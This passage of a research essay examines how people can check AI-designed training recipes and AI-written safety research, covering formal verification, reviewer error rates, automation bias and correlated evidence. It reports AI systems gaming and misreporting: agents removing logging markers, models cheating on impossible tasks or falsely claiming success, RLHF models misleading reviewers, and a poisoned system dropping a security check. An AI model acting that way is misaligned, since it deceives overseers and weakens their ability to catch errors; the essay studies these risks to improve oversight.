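Even a real gain in the score can come with new faults. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on another self-improving system. Poisoned test problems led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on internet connections. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on clean problems.

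### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI. They want each system to come with a numerical safety guarantee, which requires three things. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

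For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification would be a ranked set of driving rules. Monitors would check during each journey that conditions still matched the model, and a backup system would take over if they didn't. People would not have to understand the car's neural networks or read the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

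The guarantee is only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will then do so in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%. The real chance of success may be higher, but the proof does not show that.

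Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that one type of biological guarantee would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

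Specifying harm is also difficult, because whether advice harms someone depends on facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss letting a neural network represent concepts like harm inside a formal specification. A proof would then show that the AI avoids whatever the network labels harmful. They warn that a substitute measure that normally matches our judgement can stop matching it once an AI optimises for the measure.

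A commenter on the proponents' reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, asked how anyone could write a specification that prevents an AI from exploiting human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each. This avoids having to predict what a person will do, but if the set is wide enough to include everyone, very little may be provably safe.

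Agustín Martínez Suñé answered Dickson that the approach does not guarantee a failure rate of zero, only one that people can quantify. This is fair, and it also answers a critic of the proponents' reply who thought monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The guarantee holds only while the model is right, and monitoring is meant to detect signs that it is wrong.

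Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them accurate enough for a proof. Their other reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The AI's own model may also be impossible to inspect.

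They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them differ. People would still have to decide which specification was right in those cases.

### What people can prove about neural networks

Researchers have proved some precise claims about neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. They proved, for example, that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Each network had 300 hidden units, which are the simple computing steps between its inputs and outputs.

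A typical unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a fixed number, and replaces a negative total with zero. An exact proof may have to consider each unit both on and off, which in the worst case gives 2^300 combinations for 300 units. Katz's team ruled out most combinations without trying them.

For larger networks, verifiers calculate with ranges, as Hales did for the Kepler conjecture. But ranges don't record how quantities depend on one another. If x is between 1 and 2, a simple range calculation puts x − x between −1 and 1, though it is always 0. This extra width builds up from layer to layer, and the final range may be too wide to prove anything.

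Researchers have used more refined versions of this method to verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They usually prove that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will alter its label. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody has an equally precise definition of an honest answer.

Another approach is to extract an understandable program from a network. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote Python code for the algorithm, and researchers then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. But a proof about the extracted program covers the network only if someone also shows that the program and the network always give the same output.

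### Properties of a training recipe

Many useful claims about a recipe concern ordinary software, and a developer could require proofs of some of them now.

| Property | What a proof can show | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limit | The program never needs more than a stated amount | Whether the description of the hardware is accurate |
| Training kernel | The result is within a stated rounding error of the textbook calculation | Whether that error is small enough for training |
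| Access rule | The training job cannot read the test answers or alter the grading program | Whether the rule covers every route that matters |
| Test questions in the data | No training item exactly matches a test question | Whether a paraphrase should count as a match |

A training kernel is a small program that runs a frequently used calculation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying tables of numbers. Fast kernels add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, so the specification has to allow some error. If a kernel adds 4,096 products in ordinary single precision, a standard bound limits the error to about 0.02% of the products' combined size. A proof can establish that limit for every input, but not how the errors will affect a model after months of training.

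*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a small example of a provable access rule. An AI agent repairs programs made of logic gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. In one program, two lower gates each read two inputs and pass their results to a top gate, which is AND. The rule allows the agent to change only the lower gates.

If the agent is now given the target "the first two inputs are both 1, or the last two are", the answer for the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 should be 1. But AND, OR and XOR all give 0 when both their inputs are 0, so the second lower gate gives 0, and so does the top gate. No permitted change can produce the target, however good the agent becomes at searching. In a version with eight inputs, feedback from failed attempts cut the average number of checks from 1,094 to about 10 without changing which targets the agent could reach.

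A similar rule could have kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents from removing the markers if the logging code had been outside the code they could edit. Dalrymple and colleagues list other simple targets, including computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and AI chips that work only in permitted places. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

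The AI that proposed the training recipe made two claims that are not in the table: the next model will program better, and it will be no more likely to deceive its users. Both are about how a network will behave after training, and nobody has a theory that predicts this from the recipe in enough detail for a proof. Developers can test the model only after they have built it. Wu and colleagues also point out that a certificate for one trained model does not cover the procedure that produced it, which may give a different result the next time.

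Before training, most of the evidence for those two claims therefore has to come from small experiments, and a person still has to judge how strong that evidence is.

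## How often human reviewers miss errors

Most experiments that plant errors to measure how well people judge evidence have involved medical journals. A journal's referees read an account of some experiments and decide whether the conclusions follow, which is much like an engineer's task in reviewing a training recipe.

### Journal referees and planted errors

In a study published in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent a fictitious manuscript to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The manuscript described a trial of a migraine treatment and contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. About 200 reviewers replied. On average they found a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that its results did not support its conclusions.

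The reviewers' recommendations were better than those counts suggest. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the paper, 67 wanted revisions and 15 wanted to accept it. The reviewers who wanted to accept it had found only 17% of the major errors, compared with 39% for those who wanted to reject it.

The same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 sent back reports. Reviewers mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. If each reviewer had an independent one-in-four chance of spotting each weakness, about 10% would have found none, so some reviewers were probably much less thorough than others.

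The largest experiment also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited 609 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer was to review three published papers, several months apart. The researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to each paper. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received materials to study at home, and a third received no training.

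*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The error they noticed most often was biased assignment of patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did.

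Some reviewers may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper, so these averages could understate how many they noticed. But reviewers who approved the paper had no such reason to stop, and they reported fewer errors.

Training helped a little. On the second paper, reviewers in the two trained groups found about three major errors on average, compared with 2.13 in the untrained group. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

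The trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of those who studied at home and 84% of those who attended the training day did so, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right answer for all three papers, but reviewers who had only become harsher would also have been right more often. Because the trial included no sound papers, we can't tell whether training made approval better evidence that a paper is sound or only made approval less common.

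More specific questions may help more than general training. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial each used an online tool to assess one manuscript on nine points, such as whether the paper had switched its main outcome. They judged 6.39 points correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual reviewers. The questions were about whether a paper reported something properly, which is easier to put on a checklist than whether its conclusion is true.

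### Turning a detection rate into confidence

An average of 2.58 errors out of nine gives a reviewer about a 29% chance of reporting any particular one. Suppose a training recipe has exactly one serious flaw and an engineer has the same 29% chance of finding it. An engineer who misses the flaw will approve the recipe as readily as a sound one. If the engineer approves 95% of sound recipes, the false-pass rate is

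0.95 × (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.67

The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4. If 80% of recipes are sound, approval raises confidence only to 85%. If 20% are sound, it raises confidence to 26%.

The *BMJ* reviewers did better when judged by their verdicts. Only 24% of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the second paper. At that false-pass rate, approval would raise confidence from 80% to 94%. This may be too pessimistic, because a reviewer who asked for major revisions had not exactly approved the paper. But the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had rejected it less often than those who stayed (58% against 70%), so those who reviewed the second were probably better than average.

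The two figures differ so much because a reviewer has nine chances to reject a paper with nine major errors. A capable AI's recipe is more likely to be good apart from one mistake, so 67% seems the better starting guess.

### Automation bias

The referees in these experiments thought people had written the papers, or knew that researchers had altered them. People tend to accept a machine's work with too little checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of this bias in 2012, covering medicine, aviation and other fields. In the studies whose results they could combine, people who received wrong advice from a computer were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received no advice.

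Programmers seem to have the same tendency. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research by Ji and colleagues in which developers skipped careful review of AI-written code and rated it more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

Making people answerable for their decisions may help. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested this in 1996 with students and airline pilots, who used automated aids in simulated flights. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Bodkin and colleagues cite this result as a reason to expect engineers to understand their work better if an auditor may ask them to explain it.

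Mosier's comparison is weak evidence that accountability improves checking, because it was between people who said they felt accountable and people who didn't, and careful people may simply be more likely to feel that way. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Godlee's team asked some referees to sign their reports, and those referees found no more weaknesses than the anonymous ones. An engineer's name on an approval form is therefore little reason to expect better checking. An oral examination might work better than a signature, because an engineer has to prepare for it, but neither experiment tested one.

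Giving reviewers an AI assistant can also change what they look at. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, describe an earlier controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of the code they were checking. The developers found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones. They didn't finish sooner or feel more confident in their conclusions.

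### What developers learn when AI writes the code

People who delegate work to an AI may also become worse at reviewing that work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant capable of writing complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

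The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill that matters most for a reviewer, and smallest on questions about reading code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned to recognise errors. The AI group did not finish significantly sooner on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

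How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In screen recordings, four people had the AI write all the code, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may have preferred to ask questions.

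Larger trials fit that pattern, though their overall results differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for explanations. In trials by Liu and colleagues, with a total of 1,222 participants, AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions.

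None of these trials had participants review a flawed program, so they don't give a false-pass rate. Shen and Tamkin also studied only an hour of work with an unfamiliar library. An engineer with ten years' experience will not forget in one afternoon how to find a bug, but a new engineer who has only ever approved AI-written recipes may never learn how.

### Training a model on approval

How hard the reviewer's task is also depends on how developers trained the AI. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, training raised approval more than correctness. Reviewers of programs could write their own tests and run the code. Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test. Afterwards, some passed every test a reviewer wrote, and they were also harder to read.

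The size of this effect is in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (ICLR Blogposts), examines the code behind the experiment. In the reading task, the software cut the stories so short that between 86% and 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the story. Since the AI had little chance of learning to answer correctly, it is unsurprising that it learned to sound correct.

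Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults in one version of the reading task and switched to a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human review or the programming experiment, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They also accept that, in general, training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

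Later experiments had mixed results. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing a simulated listener's beliefs. When the listener was stubborn, the models went from inventing about one claim per conversation to more than six. But *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that training on preferences made a model no more persuasive to human participants than training on examples of persuasive writing already had. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most of the evidence that approval training makes models more agreeable is observational.

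Training that rewards a model for approval can probably make its errors harder to find, but the size of the effect in any given model is unknown. A developer could measure it by comparing how often its own reviewers pass flawed work from before and after the training.

### Programs that failed together

A developer might hope to make up for weak reviewers by using several. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar idea about software in 1986. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a program and using the majority answer, assuming that different programmers would make different mistakes.

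Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities independently write a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, and each version first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on some inputs eight failed. The study's statistics imply that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

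The students had not copied from one another. Some parts of the problem were simply harder than others, and people working alone made mistakes in the same places. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the mathematics of this a year earlier, and it applies equally to reviewers. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular flaw. If θ varies from flaw to flaw, the chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is

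average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the squared average. The variance is never negative, so differences in difficulty can only make joint misses more common.

Suppose half of all flaws are easy, so each reviewer misses them 20% of the time, and half are hard, so each reviewer misses them 80% of the time. Five reviewers will then all miss about 16% of flaws, nearly all of them hard ones, even if the reviewers never speak to one another. If every flaw were equally hard to catch, and each reviewer still missed 50% of them on average, all five would miss only about 3%.

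Yang and colleagues compared human and AI review of the same code, using 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. They traced each bug back to the change that introduced it. They chose the sample so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change went in, and people found the other half later. The sample shows whether people and AI miss the same bugs, but the 50% doesn't measure how good the human reviewers were.

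The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, the people and the AI missed 17.9% of the bugs. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 14%. Their errors were much less correlated than those in the Knight and Leveson experiment, and adding the AI was clearly worthwhile. The people were relatively better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI was relatively better at finding severe bugs.

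Other flaws can escape a whole panel of AI reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short programs. Some of the bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a particular field, such as dividing an insurance premium by 365 days instead of the actual length of the period. Detection rates for four models from three families ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much the reviewer had to know about the field. Adding another model doesn't help if it also lacks the knowledge to recognise the bug. Similarly, when people review a training recipe, a fifth engineer who reads the same report may add less than one person who knows how an earlier model went wrong.

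### How far these results apply to successor designs

Engineers at an AI company have advantages over journal referees. They can rerun an experiment, inspect the data and question the AI about its choices, and their employer pays them for the time. They also work on similar systems every day. If they use these advantages, they should detect more than 29% of errors.

Journal referees often don't look at the material underlying a paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One AI review reported an error in a paper's code that, if real, meant the paper's core data were wrong. The scientist who assessed that review commented that a human reviewer would not have opened the code. Engineers may also have less time to check work as AI produces more of it. Bodkin and colleagues found that people now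 write fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects.

Successor designs are probably harder to review than manuscripts for other reasons too. The errors planted in the medical papers were familiar mistakes in a well-understood kind of trial, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make errors that a person would not think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

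Earlier studies also found that human reviewers did worse on larger changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines. Yang and colleagues therefore suspected the same of AI reviewers, and found it. A training recipe can combine code, data and experimental results, and its most serious flaw may lie in how they interact.

The figures from journals and code therefore can't be used to calculate how often flawed successor designs pass review, but they make it unreasonable to assume that the rate is low without measuring it.

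### Planting flaws in a real review

A developer could measure how often its own panel misses errors by adding flawed designs to the normal queue. Someone outside the panel would take a design that has already worked, insert one serious flaw and keep a sealed record of it. The flaw might be a batch of test answers in the training data, or a chart that leaves out failed runs. The panel would also receive unaltered designs, because otherwise a panel that rejects everything would get a perfect score. The person with the record would withdraw each altered design before anyone could build from it.

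Reviewers may try harder if they know that some of the designs are fake. Godlee's trial gives some reassurance, since one group did not know about the study and its performance showed no statistically significant difference from that of the other groups. If planted flaws became a permanent part of the process, any extra care would help, as long as reviewers couldn't tell which designs were fake.

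A useful measurement needs a fair number of flaws. A panel with a false-pass rate of 10% has about a 12% chance of catching all of 20 planted flaws, so a perfect score on 20 is not very strong evidence. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 flaws and no misses, because

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

The panel would take a long time to review 59 complete recipes. It could review smaller changes instead and collect the results over several months, but a good score on small changes would not guarantee a good score on large ones.

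Each reviewer should record a verdict before the panel meets, so that the developer can see how much their misses overlap. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 out of 100 flaws. If their misses are independent, about nine flaws should get past both. If 20 get past both, the second reviewer catches only a third of what the first missed, and the developer might do better to replace one of them with someone who has different expertise.

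The result also depends on who chooses the flaws. Engineers will tend to plant mistakes they already know about, which their colleagues are likely to know about too. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI to sabotage research and see whether the developer's oversight catches it. The sabotage would include some flaws no engineer had thought of, though it may not resemble the AI's unintended mistakes.

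Drawing on Yang and colleagues' method, a developer could also collect test flaws from work that passed review and was only later found to be flawed, then give the original, flawed work to reviewers who had never seen it. Reviewers have already missed these flaws in at least one real review, so they should be harder to catch than flaws an engineer invents for the test.

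## Safety research written by AI

A developer can plant flaws in a training recipe and count how often reviewers find them. Reviewers can't be checked this way on the claim that a more capable model will be no more likely to deceive its users, because nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Someone has to do research before anyone can approve that claim, and many AI companies mainly plan to have AI do it, according to *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*.

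### A plan in which each model assesses the next

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that people only need to build an AI that is better than they are at alignment research and safe enough to use for it. That AI could then help them work out how to make a superintelligent AI safe, so they wouldn't have to solve that problem by themselves.

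Bowkis and colleagues describe how developers might repeat this step. People and many copies of the current model, Agent N, study its successor, Agent N+1. They combine their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each model will be able to assess the next if the gap between them stays small.

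At first, people choose the questions and decide what the results mean, while the agents write code and run experiments. Later the agents also propose research directions, invent new measurements and write the assessment. People then act like a funding body, which reads the results of a grant and decides what to support next. Their approval is evidence that Agent N+1 is safe only if they can tell a good assessment from a bad one.

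### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents with no hidden goals could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong. They set aside the possibility that a scheming agent might sabotage safety research.

Some research tasks have clear standards of success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. Other tasks are "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear standard and experts may disagree about the result. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, almost anyone can recognise a bus in a photograph, even if they can't define one precisely. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong. Asking more people won't help if they all make the same mistake, and an AI that learns from their ratings will learn the mistake too.

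Bowkis and colleagues think a safety assessment depends on at least two such tasks. One is deciding what an experiment shows about the real danger. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would, so they use honesty tests or study smaller models that they have trained to misbehave, and then judge how far the results apply to Agent N+1. The other task is combining many results that could all be wrong for the same reason.

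Human researchers make these mistakes as well. In the 19th century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had no direct evidence for it. But Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find, partly because training on approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. The agents may also write more than anyone can read carefully, or use concepts that people cannot follow. If an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, every later study that tries to improve the score will inherit the flaw.

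Today's errors are often easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of its attempts at impossible coding problems, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Anyone who knows that a task is impossible can see that a claim of success is false, but there is no equally easy way to check a claim that an honesty test will predict the behaviour of a more capable model.

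In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the aether in 1887, and physicists eventually abandoned the idea that it existed. If a new training method doesn't make a model better at programming, the next benchmark will probably show it. But a developer that believes an overoptimistic safety assessment could deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

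This argument applies less to faults that also appear in minor forms. A model that cheats on tests will probably cheat in ordinary use too, where people can catch it and change its training. The argument is much stronger for behaviour that appears only when a model has a real chance to do serious harm. Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how common such hidden errors are.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

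Bowkis and colleagues explain correlated evidence with an example in which Agent N writes ten papers, and each finds no sign that Agent N+1 is scheming. They don't give numbers, so suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, which is odds of 4 to 1 against, and that each favourable result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is.

If the papers' errors are independent, each paper doubles the odds:

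4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096

The chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%. If the papers are fully dependent, so that one result settles what the other nine will be, the ten provide only as much evidence as one. The odds are then 8 to 1 against scheming, which puts the chance of scheming at about 11%, roughly 450 times as high.

Most real cases would fall between these extremes. In the example of Bowkis and colleagues, all ten papers might assume that the "persona selection model" is correct. Roughly, this is the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. Suppose there is a chance q that the assumption is false, and that if it is false, all the experiments will give favourable results whether or not the model is scheming. If the papers are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio for n favourable papers is

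1 / (q + (1 − q)/2ⁿ)

If q is 10%, ten papers have a ratio of about 9.9, and the chance of scheming is about 2.5%. Treating the papers as independent would understate that chance by a factor of 100.

More papers would hardly help, because the ratio can never exceed 1/q, which is 10 in this case, however many the agents write. Research on the assumption itself could help a great deal. If it reduced q from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after the same ten papers would fall to about 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that the theory is equally likely to fail for scheming and non-scheming models. If it is more likely to fail for scheming ones, the papers are even weaker evidence.

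A reviewer who knew about the shared assumption could allow for it, but some connections are hard to see. The papers may come from copies of one model, the people reviewing them may share a bias, and the experiments may use similar methods. Comparing papers two at a time can miss a connection among three. Suppose each of three papers has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Any two look independent, but the chance that all three are wrong is 25%, rather than the 12.5% it would be if their errors were independent.

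The connections can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every argument based on the assumption that it can't will fail at once, in every paper that uses one.

Choosing a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but if an agent chooses them, people have to trust its judgement about what matters. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead run a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. This would give people less to read and would test whether the new studies left out anything important, though not whether the original conclusions were true.

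### Is checking easier than producing?

The plan depends on people being able to judge research that they could not have done themselves. In 2022 Leike argued that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and customers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. He admitted that some products are exceptions. Most people who take a nutritional supplement cannot tell whether it contains what the label says, because finding out requires laboratory equipment.

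Leike also pointed to peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while its four reviews together take about 12. Yet when two committees considered the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree about 63% of the time. Committees can also agree because they missed the same error.

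In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), alignment researcher John Wentworth compared people who outsource alignment research to AI with the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The expert cannot make him understand why this is impossible. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle, and making the expert more capable does not reduce it.

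He imagines someone asking an early language model whether people would be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and correctly finds no attempt to deceive anyone, so they both trust the answer. But the model has only predicted what text would usually follow the question, so its answer doesn't depend on whether the plan would work. They don't know anything has gone wrong, so they have no reason to try again.

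A critical review published with Wentworth's post replies that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If people could not recognise good work in a field, even someone who solved the alignment problem would be unable to persuade others to use the solution. Leike made the same point earlier. So human researchers can succeed only if people have some ability to evaluate this research. But persuading people is not enough, since they may accept a bad proposal just as readily.

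Wentworth had already questioned the general principle in a December 2022 post, using an example from computer science. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that a person delegating the task can reject any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a simpler one. The reviewer can also get help from a second AI, which can point out a security hole that the first has hidden in a program, and confirming the hole is usually much easier than finding it.

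Wentworth answered that people would not notice when their checks had failed, so a lack of known examples is weak evidence. Christiano replied that someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking into the program. This is a good answer for software, but alignment research often has no equivalent demonstration, because the event that would settle the question is one that everyone wants to prevent.

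In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with Christiano to whether solutions are generally easy to check. If they are, delegation should work in most fields, but if checking is often hard, people may already be relying on poor work without knowing it.

### Research that experiments can test

How easy research is to check probably depends on what kind it is, so Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work tries to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Progress in ordinary science is harder to measure, but experiments and mathematics expose many bad ideas. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, people can't rely on experiments or mathematics and can only think and argue. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the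 distant future.

The difference is in how people can test an idea, and even a very imaginative idea may be testable. Einstein's theory of relativity required new concepts, but it is not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because people could check its mathematics and predictions.

Experiments can answer only some of the questions in alignment research. A researcher can count how often a model cheats, or test whether punishing a model for revealing bad intentions makes it behave better or only makes it hide them. But no experiment can show that a list of possible dangers is complete. Carlsmith considers safety cases partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk.

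Disagreements about conceptual work can last for years. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* describes how confused people were in 2021 about whether Christiano or Eliezer Yudkowsky was right about how suddenly AI would overtake human abilities. Two AI systems that disagreed might argue just as plausibly, leaving their reviewers just as unsure which to believe.

Recent results support Carlsmith's optimism about research with measurable results. In a 2026 study, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to train ten common faults, including deception and flattery, out of models. The agents' methods improved safety scores without reducing the models' abilities, and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the model it produced remained safer in a separate test with longer conversations.

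Leike (2026) argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people can make much of the field measurable in this way. For example, researchers can train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and see how much of the strong model's ability they recover. Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers and 75% when trained on the weak model's answers. Training on the weak model's answers has then recovered three-quarters of the gap. The measurement is precise, but somebody still has to judge whether a weak model supervising a strong one is a good stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI.

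Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the May 2026 argument, raised a related concern in a comment on Leike's post. Even a routine programming task involves many small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to report. A reviewer cannot separate these from the measurable part of the work and check them all. Leike answered that most of these judgements matter little, and that people will still oversee the important results for some time. This oversight may be enough to correct errors that people recognise, but it doesn't help with errors that agents and people share.

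Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating conceptual research. Agents could test whether a new review method helps physicists from other fields reach a recent result in string theory that was not in the AI's training data. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether the method helps people find them.

Wentworth doubted that the two kinds of research are so easy to separate. He had found published estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds for how long cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals. Repeating the experiments might only reproduce both numbers. He thought one experiment had instead measured how long the chemicals took to clear the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that once an AI has suggested this explanation, people can design an experiment to test it. Wentworth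 agreed that people can usually check a suggestion, but said they cannot check an AI's claim that a paper is missing nothing.

His objection is especially important for a safety assessment, because anyone who approves one has to believe that it leaves out no serious danger.

Reviewers can also consider who wrote the assessment. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a detailed alibi partly because most suspects could not have invented one so consistent, though a superintelligent suspect could. A careful safety report is likewise weaker evidence when its author could have written an equally convincing one about an unsafe model. Carlsmith suggests studying how an AI behaves on problems that people can check, to learn how far to trust it on problems they can't.

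### Clymer's conditions for handing over the work

At some point people may contribute so little that their approval no longer makes the work safer. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, described this in 2025 as passing the buck to AI. In his example, agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. A researcher still has to approve deployments, but Clymer calls this person a rubber stamp. Checking every task in an eight-hour day would leave less than three seconds for each.

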